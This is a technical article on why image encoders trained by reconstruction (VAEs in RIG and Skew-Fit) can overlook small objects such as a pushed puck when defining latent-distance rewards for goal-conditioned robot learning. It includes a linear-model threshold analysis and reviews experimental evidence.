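# Why encoders trained to reconstruct images overlook small objects when they measure distance to a goal

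## How an image encoder comes to define the distance to a goal

A robot can receive a task as a picture of how the scene should look when the task is done. To learn the task by trial and error, the robot also needs a measure of how close the current scene is to that picture. One common measure uses an encoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers. The encoder compresses both the current camera image and the goal picture, and the distance between the two lists is the measure. Anything the encoder leaves out of its lists has no effect on that distance. Encoders trained to reconstruct whole images may preserve the robot's arm well and a small object on the table poorly, even when the task concerns only the object.

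In one simulated task, for example, an arm has to push a small puck across a table, past fixed barriers, to the puck's position in a goal picture. The picture also shows the arm, at some distance from the puck. *ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) describes a policy that lined up its arm with the arm in such pictures but left the puck out of place, and attributes this to the reward, which came from an encoding of the entire image, including the arm. The policy was trained with Skew-Fit (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2020). Skew-Fit builds on an earlier system, Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals (RIG), and uses the same reward (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018, *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*).

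### Goals in the form of images

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that picks an action for each observation, by trial and error. After each action the learner receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less. In the standard setting, an engineer writes one reward function for one task. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning instead trains a single policy to reach any goal it is given. The goal is an extra input to both the policy and the reward, and training maximises the return averaged over many goals.

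RIG and related methods learn a value function Q(s, a, g), which estimates the return from taking action a in situation s while pursuing goal g. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next situation. A flaw in the reward therefore spreads into the value estimates and then into the policy.

Nair and colleagues specify the goal with an image of the outcome the agent should bring about. In a simulator, a list of object coordinates could serve as the goal, but a robot in a kitchen or workshop has no such list, and the list's length would change whenever someone added or removed an object. An image has the same number of pixels however many objects are in view, and the user only has to arrange the scene once and photograph it.

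The difficulty is then how to define the reward. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the two usual options. The reward can be 1 when the agent has accomplished the goal and 0 otherwise, but then the agent gets no guidance until it first succeeds, which may take a long time. It can also be the negative of the distance between the current state and the goal, so that it rises as the agent gets closer. With camera images, the second option requires a distance between images, and the obvious candidate is the pixel-by-pixel difference.

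Pixel distance makes a poor reward because similar arrangements of objects can produce very different images. Dimming the lights, for example, changes every pixel without moving any object. A subtler problem is that pixel distance can stay the same as the puck gets closer to its target. Suppose the puck covers n pixels and differs in brightness from the table by c. If the puck does not overlap its target, the current and goal images differ in 2n pixels (the n it covers now and the n it should cover), so the squared pixel distance is 2nc² whether the puck is three centimetres away or twenty. A policy that pushes the puck most of the way therefore earns no extra reward until the puck begins to overlap the target.

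### The variational autoencoder

RIG replaces pixel distance with a distance between compressed images, and the compressor is a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE consists of two networks that train together. The encoder compresses an image into a short vector, the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, give the standard construction. For an image s, the encoder outputs two numbers for each entry i of the code, a mean μᵢ and a spread σᵢ. The code itself is a random draw,

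zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ,

where εᵢ is noise from a standard normal distribution. The decoder takes the draw z and predicts a value for every pixel. Because the noise enters as a separate ingredient, training can adjust the means and spreads by ordinary gradient descent.

Both networks train to maximise one objective with two terms:

E[log p(s | z)] − β · KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the true image, averaged over the random draws. Its negative is the reconstruction loss, which is the training error summed over the pixels of the rebuilt image. Nair and colleagues measure the error at each pixel as the cross-entropy between the true and predicted values, while Pong and colleagues use the squared difference. A pixel on the puck counts as much in this sum as a pixel on the arm or on bare table.

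The second term is a penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it compares q(z | s), the distribution from which the encoder draws the code for one image, with p(z), a fixed standard normal distribution that does not depend on the image. For a single entry the penalty works out at

½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²),

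which is zero when the mean is 0 and the spread is 1. If that holds for every image, the entry is pure noise and the decoder can learn nothing from it. To carry information, an entry must either move its mean from image to image or shrink its spread, and both raise the penalty. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, accordingly treat the penalty as an upper limit on the information that the code transmits about each image.

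The factor β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that information. At β = 1, the objective is Kingma and Welling's original one, a lower bound on the log-probability of the image under the model. *Beta-VAE* (Higgins et al., 2017) made the weight adjustable, and values above 1 force the code to carry less information. Nair and colleagues set β to 5 in RIG, and Pong and colleagues used 20 for the pushing task.

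Together, the noise and the penalty also make distances between codes meaningful. Since each code is a noisy draw, the decoder will sometimes confuse an image with one whose code lies nearby. Burgess and colleagues point out that this confusion adds the least reconstruction error when the two images are alike pixel by pixel, so training tends to place such images close together in the code. They illustrate this with pictures of a single blob at varying positions. Under a strong penalty, the VAE uses two entries of the code to represent the blob's position, and a small change in either entry shifts the blob a little. Distance in this code keeps growing as the blob moves further away, whereas pixel distance levels off. This is the best argument for measuring progress in the code. But closeness in the code still derives from closeness in pixels, and the pictures in this example contained only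 the blob.

Once training is over, RIG drops the random draw and takes the encoder's mean as the code, z = e(s) = μ(s). The latent distance between the current image and the goal image is the ordinary Euclidean distance between their codes,

‖z − g‖ = √(Σᵢ (zᵢ − gᵢ)²),

where g = e(goal image). Nair and colleagues also considered a version that weights each entry by the precision with which the encoder fixes it, and settled on equal weights.

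In the pushing task of Pong and colleagues, the encoder compresses an image of 48 by 48 pixels, 2,304 in all, into four numbers. The hand and the puck each move in a plane, so four numbers are just enough to give both positions and describe the scene completely. But nothing in the objective requires the encoder to use two of them for the puck.

### Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals, step by step

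In RIG, the robot first moves under a simple exploration policy, such as a random one, and stores its camera images. Nair and colleagues gathered 10,000 images this way for their simulated pushing tasks. No one labels the images or marks any object in them.

The VAE then trains on this collection. Its codes never match the standard normal distribution exactly, so RIG fits a normal distribution to the codes of the training images, with a separate mean and variance for each entry of the code, and uses that distribution from then on.

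In the practice phase that follows, RIG starts each episode by drawing a code from the fitted distribution and using it as the goal. This goal is called imagined because it doesn't come from a real picture, although the decoder could render one from it. Imagined goals let the robot practise without anyone supplying pictures, but some of them may be impossible. Nguyen, Ton and colleagues (2025), in *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination*, note that a sampled code can represent an object floating in mid-air or cutting into a solid surface, and they extend RIG with physical constraints to filter out such goals.

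During the episode, the encoder compresses each camera image into a code. The policy receives only the codes of the current image and the goal, not the pixels, and outputs an action. RIG adds some noise to the action for exploration, and the robot moves. RIG stores each step in memory with the image before the action, the action, the image after it, and the goal.

To train the value function, RIG draws records from this memory and often changes the goal in them, so that one arm movement can provide training data for many goals. This relabelling is valid because the action's effect on the scene does not depend on the goal. Only the reward does, and RIG can recompute it for any goal. RIG samples about half of the training goals afresh from the fitted distribution. The other half are codes of images that the robot reached later in the same episode, a technique from an earlier method called hindsight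 experience replay.

The reward for a record is the negative latent distance between the image after the action and the goal,

r = −‖e(s′) − g‖,

where s′ is the image after the action. With this reward RIG updates the value function and the policy. As the policy improves, the robot reaches scenes that the first random movements never produced, so RIG also continues to train the VAE on a mixture of old and new images. When a user finally supplies a real goal picture, the encoder turns it into a code and the policy pursues that code exactly as it pursued the imagined ones.

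Nair and colleagues reported that this worked on simulated and physical robot arms, and the reward is still in use. *GoalLadder* (2025), which picks its goal image from a pool of rated candidates, rewards the agent with the negative Euclidean distance between learned codes.

### Three jobs for one encoder

The same encoder supplies the policy's input, the space from which RIG samples imagined goals, and the reward. Nair and colleagues present this sharing as efficient, and it is, but it also means that anything the encoder omits is missing from all three. Suppose that two images differ only in the position of the puck and that the encoder gives both the same code. The policy then takes the same action for both, because its inputs are identical. No imagined goal specifies a place for the puck, so the robot never practises moving it to a chosen position. The reward does not change when the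 puck moves. Relabelling does not solve this, because the images that the robot reached later pass through the same encoder before they become goals.

The omission can also be hard to notice, because latent distance can improve steadily over training while the object stays where it was. When Nair and colleagues trained a physical arm to push a puck, they had no access to the puck's true position during training, so they tracked progress by latent distance and measured the puck's final distance from its target by hand.

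Even if an encoder doesn't omit the puck entirely, its code may change very little when the puck moves. Suppose the current code and the goal code differ by 2 in an entry that follows the arm and by 0.1 in an entry that follows the puck. The latent distance is √(2² + 0.1²), or about 2.002. Aligning the arm alone reduces it to 0.1, while placing the puck alone only reduces it to 2. A perfect optimiser would still place the puck, because the distance reaches zero only when both match, but a learner with noisy value estimates gets almost no signal to do so. The policy's input still contains the puck's position, though, and weighting the code's entries differently could make the puck count for more in the distance, which would be impossible if the code omitted its position.

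The choice among the proposed remedies therefore depends first on whether the object is missing from the code or is present but contributes little to the distance. If it is missing, the encoder's training has to change; otherwise, changing the distance may be enough.

They also disagree on who decides which objects count. A goal image does not settle this, because it shows the arm, the puck and the table alike. RIG's pushing task includes a target position for the hand as well as one for the puck, so a policy that aligns the arm has completed part of the task. Wang and colleagues hold that people who specify a manipulation task usually mean the movable objects and not the arm. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) addresses the same ambiguity in robots that observe coordinates instead of images. If the goal is a complete state, the robot's pose becomes a condition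 of success whether or not anyone cares about it. The paper therefore lets the user state with each goal which variables have to match. A reconstruction-trained encoder has no such input, so the pixels of the training images determine by default which objects count. Should an engineer choose the relevant objects before training, should the user choose them with each request, or can a learning method find them without either?

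## Why reconstruction favours whatever changes the most pixels

If nobody specifies which objects matter, the training objective determines which ones the encoder represents. Encoding a factor of the scene, such as the position of the arm or of the puck, lowers the reconstruction loss and raises the penalty. Training keeps the factor in the code if the loss falls by more than the penalty rises. Nobody can calculate these two changes exactly for a deep network, but both have short formulas for a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder. The formulas give a precise condition for a small object to drop out of the code, and experiments on deep networks broadly agree with it.

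### The threshold in a linear model

Suppose that every training image is the sum of a constant picture and a few patterns of brightness, one for each factor. From image to image, a random number with a standard normal distribution scales each pattern up or down. The numbers are independent, and no two patterns share a pixel. If a change of one standard deviation in a factor alters n pixels by a contrast c each, the factor's pixel variance, summed over those pixels, is

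L = nc².

A pattern that brightens and dims is a crude stand-in for an object that moves, but it makes the calculation exact.

The linear encoder computes each mean as a weighted sum of pixels, and the decoder predicts each pixel as a weighted sum of the code's entries plus a constant. In this model, the true pixel values vary around the decoder's predictions with variance s². The reconstruction loss is then the squared error divided by 2s², so the same error adds more to the loss when s² is smaller.

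Now take one entry of the code that follows one factor. Part of the entry's variance comes from the factor, and the rest is noise that the encoder adds. Let r be the fraction that is noise. The best decoder for this entry leaves a squared error of rL: almost none if the entry is nearly noiseless, and the factor's whole variance if the entry is pure noise. For a given r, the penalty is lowest when the entry's total variance is 1, and it then averages ½ ln(1/r). Training therefore minimises

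rL/(2s²) + (β/2) ln(1/r)

over values of r between 0 and 1. The reconstruction loss on the left grows with r, while the penalty on the right shrinks. Their sum has zero slope at r = βs²/L. If L is greater than βs², this value is below 1 and is the minimum. Otherwise the sum keeps falling until r reaches 1, where the entry is pure noise and the dimension is inactive.

For a factor above the threshold, the code carries ½ ln(L/βs²) nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The encoder's mean, which RIG uses to measure latent distance, has variance 1 − βs²/L. The remaining squared error is rL, which equals βs² for every such factor, so omitting a small object can be optimal. If the puck's total variance is less than βs², leaving it out of the code adds less error than remains for the arm after it has been encoded.

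Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, prove the same threshold for any number of factors and entries. Posterior collapse is the usual name for entries going inactive. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, had already shown that the decoder of the best linear VAE consists of the images' principal components, each rescaled. Principal components are the directions in pixel space along which a set of images varies most. In the model above, they are the arm's pattern and the puck's pattern, and the values of L are their variances.

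These results describe the best solution, which training might not reach. Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE*, analysed training itself, in the limit of very large images and small learning steps, and found the same threshold. When β is below it, gradient descent learns the factor after a plateau that lasts longer the higher β is, whereas above it the factor stays out of the code however long training runs. A popular remedy is to start β at zero and raise it gradually. Ichikawa and Hukushima find that this can speed up learning but leads to the same final state, and Lucas and colleagues report that in their deep networks the code entries typically went inactive again once β was back at its normal value.

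### An arm of 1,000 pixels and a puck of 20

If the arm changes 1,000 pixels and the puck changes 20, both with a contrast of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the pixel variances are 10 for the arm and 0.2 for the puck. These numbers are made up for illustration.

Over random pairs of current and goal images, the puck's share of the average squared latent distance is its code variance divided by the total code variance. A linear autoencoder with no penalty or noise can preserve pixel distances exactly. When it does, its code variances equal the pixel variances, and the puck's share is 0.2/10.2, or about 2%, while the VAE gives very different figures.

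| βs² | Arm: code variance | Puck: code variance | Arm: information (nats) | Puck: information (nats) | Puck's share of squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.95 | 3.45 | 1.50 | 49% |
| 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.75 | 2.65 | 0.69 | 43% |
| 0.15 | 0.985 | 0.25 | 2.10 | 0.14 | 20% |
| 0.20 | 0.980 | 0 | 1.96 | 0 | 0% |

The VAE raises the puck's share because the penalty brings the total variance of every active entry to 1, whether the factor behind it changes many pixels or few. As long as the puck is well above the threshold, it contributes nearly as much to the distance as the arm. Its share drops steeply as βs² approaches 0.2, and is zero from there upwards. The code contains the puck but gives it less than a tenth of the distance only in a narrow range, from about 0.18 to 0.2. With one entry per object, a linear VAE is therefore more likely to omit a small object than to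 encode it faintly, as a plain autoencoder that preserves pixel distances always does.

### Variance instead of area

The formulas suggest two corrections to the common summary that an encoder allots capacity to objects according to how much of the image they cover.

Capacity grows only with the logarithm of pixel variance, once that variance passes a threshold. The arm in the example changes fifty times as many pixels as the puck, yet at βs² = 0.05 it receives less than four times as much information. Variance grows with the square of contrast, so doubling the puck's contrast quadruples its variance to 0.8, and a contrast of about 0.7 would give its 20 pixels as much total variance as the arm. Painting the puck a brighter colour could therefore bring it back into the code without changing the training method. Multiplying the loss on the puck's pixels works in a similar way.

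How much an object moves across the training images matters just as much. L measures how widely a factor's pixels vary across those images, so it is zero for a puck that never moves, however large or bright the puck is. If the puck's pattern varies half as widely, L falls to a quarter. During RIG's initial exploration, the arm moves constantly, while the puck moves only when the arm hits it. An encoder trained on such images can omit the puck because it moved too rarely, even if it was large enough to be encoded otherwise.

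A table that looks the same in every image takes up none of the code's capacity, even if it fills most of the picture. Lucas and colleagues show that the decoder's constant term reproduces the average image, and in Wang and Ziyin's analysis including such a term has the same effect as subtracting the average before training. A background that changes can take up capacity even if the change is slight. Suppose the lighting varies by 0.02, a fifth of the puck's contrast, across all 2,304 pixels of a 48-by-48 image. Its pixel variance is 2,304 × 0.02², or about 0.92, more than four times the puck's. At any setting of βs² between 0.2 and 0.92, the linear VAE would encode the change in lighting and omit the puck.

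### What changes when the arm and the puck move

An arm that swings by more than its own width uncovers one set of pixels and covers another, and scaling a single pattern cannot describe this change. If an object of n pixels appears equally often in each of m non-overlapping places, its variance splits evenly over m − 1 patterns, with nc²/m in each. For the 1,000-pixel arm and four places, this gives three patterns, each with a variance of 2.5. At βs² = 0.05, each pattern gets an entry with a code variance of 0.98, so the arm contributes 2.94 to the squared distance instead of 0.995. If the puck still contributes 0.75, the puck's share falls from 43% to 20%.

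The puck moves too, and because it is small, it can occupy many more separate positions on the table than the arm can. With ten positions, its variance splits into nine patterns of 0.02 each. These add up to 0.18, but each is below the threshold of 0.05, so the linear VAE omits the puck completely. Movement therefore makes the puck harder to encode both because the arm takes up more entries and because the puck's own variance is split into patterns below the threshold.

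The length of the code also limits what the encoder can keep. Wang and Ziyin show that a linear VAE with fewer entries than factors keeps the factors with the largest variance. Pong and colleagues used a code of four numbers for the pushing task. With a code that short, a linear encoder would omit the puck at any β if the arm's movement produced four patterns with more variance than the puck's.

Nonlinear networks can merge many patterns into a few coordinates, such as the two for the position of the single blob. The linear count therefore overestimates the dimensions needed for both the arm and the puck. But an arm with several joints still has several coordinates that can vary independently, while a puck on a table has two.

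The model also treats the arm and the puck as independent, but in a pushing task the arm moves the puck. If their patterns have a correlation of 0.5, the second principal component has a variance of about 0.15 instead of 0.2. This component contains roughly the part of the puck's position that the arm's position does not predict. Its threshold is also lower, so at βs² = 0.17 the puck would have its own entry in the code if it moved independently, but not if it moved with the arm. The decoder could still draw a puck in each image, placed where pucks usually are when the arm is in that position, so someone looking at the reconstructions might wrongly conclude that the code contained the puck.

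### How high the threshold is in practice

The threshold is the product of β and s², so β alone does not determine it. Lucas and colleagues point out that many public VAE programs fix s² at 1. With β = 1 and pixel values between 0 and 1, an object with a contrast of 0.1 must then cover more than 100 pixels for a linear VAE to encode it. If the same program received pixel values from 0 to 255, every L would be 65,025 times larger and the puck would be far above the threshold. The β values of RIG and Skew-Fit are not directly comparable, because the two systems measure reconstruction error differently. RIG's cross-entropy loss also departs from the Gaussian assumption behind the formula.

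Lucas and colleagues recommend learning s² together with the rest of the network. In the linear model, the best value is the average variance of the components that the code omits. If the code contains the arm and nothing else in a 2,304-pixel image varies except the puck, this average is the puck's variance, 0.2, divided by 2,303, which is less than 0.0001. The puck's variance is far above that, so training would add the puck to the code if the code had a free entry. By this account, the code omits the puck largely because s² was fixed at a badly chosen value.

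Wang and Ziyin dispute that learning s² is a cure. They show that for some data the code still loses every factor when s² is learnable. They also show that a standard VAE is certain to avoid this only when β is below 1, and systems such as RIG use values well above 1. Lucas and colleagues' results with deep networks are another reason for caution. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, networks that learned s² from a starting value of 10 ended with 74% of their code entries inactive, against 27% from a starting value of 0.001. The linear theory predicts no such dependence on the starting value.

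A smaller disagreement is over whether letting the encoder learn how much noise to add causes collapse. Wang and Ziyin conclude that it does not, since the threshold is the same if the noise variance is fixed at 1. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) lists it as a cause. Wang and Ziyin's formula for fixed noise suggests how both could be right. With a noise variance of σ², the threshold is βs²σ², so fixing the variance below 1 would keep factors that a VAE with learnable noise drops.

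According to Ichikawa and Hukushima, when β falls below the variance of the background noise (with s² = 1), any entries that the real factors leave unused start to encode that noise, and the model fits the underlying pattern less well. This distorts latent distances, because the penalty brings the variance of noise-filled entries close to 1 as well. In a code of ten entries, eight of them filled with camera noise, the arm and the puck would each account for only about a tenth of the squared distance. The best β in their analysis equals the noise variance, which keeps the true factor in the code and the noise out of it.

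### The order in which trained networks encode things

Wang and Ziyin tested their thresholds on nonlinear networks with five-entry codes, trained on MNIST. The linear theory, applied to the pixel variances of the digits, predicts that the five entries go inactive one after another as β rises from 2.57 to 5.12. The networks' generated images became blurrier and more alike over this range. At a β of about 5, the code collapsed completely and the output became constant.

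Lucas and colleagues varied s² instead. In deep MNIST networks with 200 entries, the proportion of inactive entries fell from 90% at s² = 10 to 27% at 1, 3% at 0.1 and none at 0.01, as the theory predicts. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the same four settings gave 81%, 3%, 33% and none. The linear model has no equivalent of the rise from 3% to 33%. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the effect in deep networks, but it can't reliably predict whether a particular factor will be in the code.

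Both experiments counted entries without identifying what they encoded. Burgess and colleagues did so using images of white shapes on a black background that differ in position, size, type and rotation. They trained a decoder that received the true values of these factors through noisy channels. During training, they raised the target for the total information the channels could carry from 0.5 to 25 nats, and recorded which factors received it. Below 5 nats, all of the information was split equally between horizontal and vertical position. Size began to receive some at about 6 nats, followed by shape type and rotation. The reconstructions were blurs in the right place at 3.1 nats, and had the right size at 7.3, the right shape at 15.4 and the right rotation at 23.8.

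This order fits the pixel account. A shape drawn in the wrong place produces errors both where it is and where it should be, whereas one drawn slightly too large is wrong only around its edge. A full beta-VAE, which had to find the factors by itself in coloured versions of these images, also encoded the most information about position, followed by size, shape, rotation and colour. In both cases, however, the factors all belonged to a single object, so the results don't show how an encoder treats a small object alongside a large one.

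In *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces*, Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2018) simulated a seven-jointed arm and two balls of different sizes. The arm can grasp one ball, while the other moves at random as a distraction. They trained a beta-VAE with a ten-entry code on 64-by-64 images in which the balls took random positions. They set β to 150 and raised the target for information in the code from 0 to 12 nats over the first 400,000 of a million training steps. The network usually encoded the larger ball first and added the smaller one when the target had risen far enough. In the code they display, two entries tracked one ball, two tracked the other, and six were inactive.

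Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the arm and the puck, and it supports the predicted order. It also shows that a small object can have its own entries if the code has room. It is less informative about the threshold, because testing that would require varying the balls' size and contrast separately. It also doesn't compare an object with a robot, because the training images varied the positions of the balls and none of the active entries followed the arm.

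Laversanne-Finot and colleagues then used this effect to separate the balls. The two coordinates of one ball change about equally many pixels, so their entries carry similar amounts of information. Sorting the entries by information and pairing neighbours therefore tends to put each ball's coordinates together, without anyone labelling the balls. The robot then practised goals defined on one pair at a time and measured distance in those two entries only, so the wandering ball no longer affected the distance to a goal for the graspable ball. Over 10,000 episodes, the robot moved the graspable ball to about as many parts of the scene as it did with hand-written coordinates. With an ordinary VAE (β = 1), which mixed the balls' positions across its entries, the pairing made exploration worse.

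### Evidence from photographs

Real camera images vary in far more ways than a scene of two balls. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) study how well reconstruction serves a second task on such images, naming the object in a photograph. Their theorem concerns a linear encoder whose code feeds both a decoder, which rebuilds the image, and a predictor, which outputs the label. A weight in the loss balances the two tasks. The best code consists of the principal components of the images when all the weight is on reconstruction, and of whatever predicts the label when all the weight is on the label. The same code is best for both tasks only if the strongest patterns of variation among the images, as many as the code has entries, coincide with the strongest patterns among the labels. A second theorem extends the analysis to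 high-capacity nonlinear encoders, throughout training if the decoder is linear and at the start of training otherwise.

"Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception" tests whether the parts of an image that matter most for reconstruction are also the most useful for recognising objects. It splits each picture in TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, into components ordered by variance. A network trained on the top components, which account for 90% of the pixel variance, named the object correctly in 45% of test images. A network trained on the bottom components, which account for only 20% of the variance, reached 55%. (The variance percentages add up to more than 100 because the two sets overlap.) The paper also tracks autoencoders during training and finds that they learn the top components first and the bottom ones exponentially more slowly. An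 encoder whose training stops early may therefore lack features it had the capacity to learn.

The mismatch was small for images without a background and grew with cluttered backgrounds, finer categories and higher resolution. This fits the linear VAE, in which a background takes up capacity only if it changes, as it does from one photograph to the next. Robot scenes often have a fixed camera and table, so they are more like the images without a background. In such scenes, the moving arm is the main source of irrelevant variance.

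Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, accept these measurements but interpret them differently. Variance is so concentrated that a bottom set with 20% of it has to include nearly all of the components. In CIFAR-10, another collection of small photographs, the first five components account for 90% of the variance and the other 3,067 for the remaining 10%. The bottom set could therefore do better because it is so much larger. When Ramesh and colleagues compared bands with equal numbers of components, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was highest for the top band and fell to 20% for the last, which is twice the accuracy of guessing. They conclude that the top components are usually the most useful, and that nearly every part of the spectrum contains some information about the label.

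On this point Ramesh and colleagues have the better argument, and the 45% and 55% figures do not show that low-variance components are individually more useful. But the redundancy they found is a property of tasks such as recognising objects or estimating depth. A photograph of a dog contains evidence of the dog in its outline, its fur and often its surroundings, so an encoder can lose much of the image and still support the right label. A puck's position affects only its own pixels and perhaps a shadow. If the code omits those, the rest of the image does not show where the puck is, except to the extent that the arm's position predicts it. Classification experiments therefore cannot establish how often encoders lose small objects in robot scenes, and they may well understate the damage when they do.

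Another result from Balestriero and LeCun does apply here, because it concerns the reconstruction loss itself. They trained pairs of autoencoders on ten categories of photographs, adding a classification loss to one member of each pair. The two could reach the same reconstruction error on training and test images, yet classification accuracy using their codes ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. We therefore can't tell what a code contains from a good reconstruction score alone. In the example of the arm and the puck at βs² = 0.05, omitting the puck raises the squared error by 0.15 over the whole image. This is less than 0.0001 for each of the 2,304 pixels, an increase that an engineer watching the training curve could easily overlook.

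## The case for reconstructing the whole image

An encoder that may overlook small objects can still be the best choice if the alternatives require information that nobody has. Masking an image or training an object detector requires someone to identify the objects first. Nair and colleagues designed RIG for a robot whose only input is a camera. Earlier systems that learned from images also needed human demonstrations, features from a pre-trained object detector, or a reward computed from true positions. RIG needs none of these, and it makes no assumption about which objects later tasks will involve. A user might ask the robot to move its hand to a certain place today and to leave a door half open tomorrow, and an encoder that reconstructs the whole image could serve for both tasks.

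The same encoder can also handle a changing number of objects. Nair and colleagues trained a policy in a simulated scene that always contained two pucks, then tested it with none, one or two. It performed as well with fewer pucks as with both, without any change to the network. They did not test more than two pucks, which would be harder because the code has a fixed length and each new puck needs two more coordinates.

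Plain whole-image encoders still produce good results. *GoalLadder* trains a VAE on everything the agent sees, using a 16-entry code and a light penalty (β = 0.1). A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, picks the goal image. Mean success was about 95% over three random seeds on two classic control problems and five simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole, nearly matching an agent trained on the true reward. An earlier method had removed the robot from the images to help the vision-language model judge them, but *GoalLadder* worked with the robot in view. However, its goal images come from the agent's own attempts, so the arm in them is usually where it needs to be to complete the task. Aligning the arm with the goal image is then a useful step, which it would not be if the image showed the arm far from the puck.

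### RIG's results in simulation and on a real arm

Nair and colleagues tested RIG on simulated tasks with a seven-jointed arm: moving the hand to a position, pushing one or two pucks, opening a door, and picking up a small ball. They repeated the training with five random seeds. They also trained an "oracle" that received true positions as its observations and computed its reward from them, and adapted three earlier methods, one of which used pixel distance as its reward and another the distance between the codes of a plain autoencoder. RIG outperformed all three methods, even though they practised on real goal images from the test distribution and RIG did not. It came close to the oracle in final distance and the amount of practice it needed, and did better than the oracle with two pucks.

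The score in these simulations was the distance of the objects, including the arm, from their goals, so a policy could improve its score without touching the puck. Comparing with the oracle only partly corrects for this, because the oracle's reward also counted the arm. Nair and colleagues suspect that the oracle did worse with two pucks because its reward had local minima, where every small movement makes the reward worse. For example, an arm that has already reached its own target must leave it to push a puck. Matching the oracle is therefore weaker evidence of good puck placement than it seems.

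The images used to train the encoder may also have made its task easier. Nair and colleagues describe them as the product of an exploration policy, but Pong and colleagues, who include several of RIG's developers, later wrote that RIG's VAE had been pre-trained on images sampled uniformly from the possible states of each task. In such images the puck appears equally often everywhere on the table, whereas a randomly moving arm would leave it at its starting point most of the time. RIG does not depend entirely on uniform sampling. In another experiment, Nair and colleagues trained the VAE only on images that the policy itself had produced, updating it every 3,000 steps, and still obtained a good policy. For the pushing task, they made this experiment slightly easier by reducing the area of possible goals by a quarter.

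The results on a real arm are more convincing. With about 25,000 samples of interaction, RIG learned to push a puck toward a target. Over 15 test attempts, the puck ended 4.5 ± 2.5 cm from its target (mean and standard deviation), compared with 14.9 ± 5.4 cm for the baseline that used pixel distance. This distance does not depend on the arm's final position, so arm alignment alone cannot explain the result, which is the best evidence that RIG's latent code represented the puck.

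The learning curve plots only latent distance, so it does not show how well latent distance tracked the puck. A reviewer of Nair and colleagues' paper had asked for a figure showing how the latent reward correlated with the oracle's reward, which the simulator could have supplied, but the final paper does not include one.

### Why equal weights worked better

Nair and colleagues also compared three rewards while keeping the rest of RIG the same. The first was the Euclidean latent distance. The second weighted each entry of the code by its precision, the inverse variance of the noise the encoder adds, so that the reward measured the goal code's log-probability. The third was pixel error, computed after decoding the goal code into an image. On the pushing task, latent distance did much better than log-probability and led to faster learning than pixel error. Across the three simulated tasks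 in the full comparison, it matched or beat both.

Nair and colleagues suspect that log-probability did badly because some entries have very little noise, which makes the rewards extremely large. Another possible reason is that precision weighting cancels the equalising effect of the VAE penalty, as it does in the linear model. At βs² = 0.05, the noise variance is 0.005 for the arm's entry and 0.25 for the puck's, so precision weighting multiplies the arm's squared difference by 200 and the puck's by 4. The puck's share of the squared distance falls from 43% to about 1.5%, which is lower than its 2% share of pixel distance.

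This would also help explain why the plain autoencoder, which has no penalty to equalise its entries, did poorly as a source of rewards. If this explanation is right, whole-image reconstruction works best when combined with the VAE penalty and equal weights, which give a small object a large share of the distance once the code contains it. Nair and colleagues did not measure these shares, but they found that values of β from about 1 to 10 all worked, so RIG's success did not depend on one finely tuned penalty.

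### Skew-Fit: giving rare images more weight

Defenders of reconstruction can also argue that the problem is the training images, in which the puck rarely moves, and that the solution is to train on images in which it moves more.

The effect can be large. Suppose that the puck covers n pixels with contrast c and appears in non-overlapping places with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Its total pixel variance is then

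nc²(1 − Σpₖ²).

For the 20-pixel puck with a contrast of 0.1, nc² is 0.2. If the puck is at its starting point in 90% of images and in one other place in the remaining 10%, the variance is 0.036, and at βs² = 0.05 a linear VAE doesn't encode the puck's position. If both places are equally common, the variance rises to 0.1 and the VAE does encode it, even though the puck's size and brightness are the same.

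Skew-Fit makes rare images more common without anyone having to identify them. Its aim is a policy that can reach every possible state on request, which requires goals that are as varied as possible and a policy that reaches them reliably. Pong and colleagues add three steps to RIG. First, the VAE estimates how probable each stored image is, by averaging over ten draws of its code. Next, each image receives the weight

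w(s) = q(s)^α,

where q(s) is the estimated probability density and α is negative. At α = −1, an image that is a tenth as probable as another receives ten times its weight. Finally, the VAE trains on images drawn in proportion to these weights. Depending on the task, the next practice goals come from the retrained VAE or from the reweighted images. Pursuing them produces more of the rare situations, which then enter the memory for the next round.

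Pong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the goals converge to a uniform distribution over the possible states. Even if the estimated densities are inexact, a small enough amount of reweighting always makes the distribution more varied, as long as the logarithms of the estimated and true densities are positively correlated.

The Skew-Fit paper tested the method's effect on the VAE separately, using images of a simulated door that was closed in most of them. It measured negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, on images that showed all door angles equally often. A VAE trained on the unbalanced collection scored 20,178.0, and one trained on uniform images scored 20,175.4. Training on the unbalanced collection with Skew-Fit gave 20,175.9, which closes about four-fifths of the gap. The whole gap is only about 0.013% of the score, another sign that an overall reconstruction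 measure can reveal little about an object.

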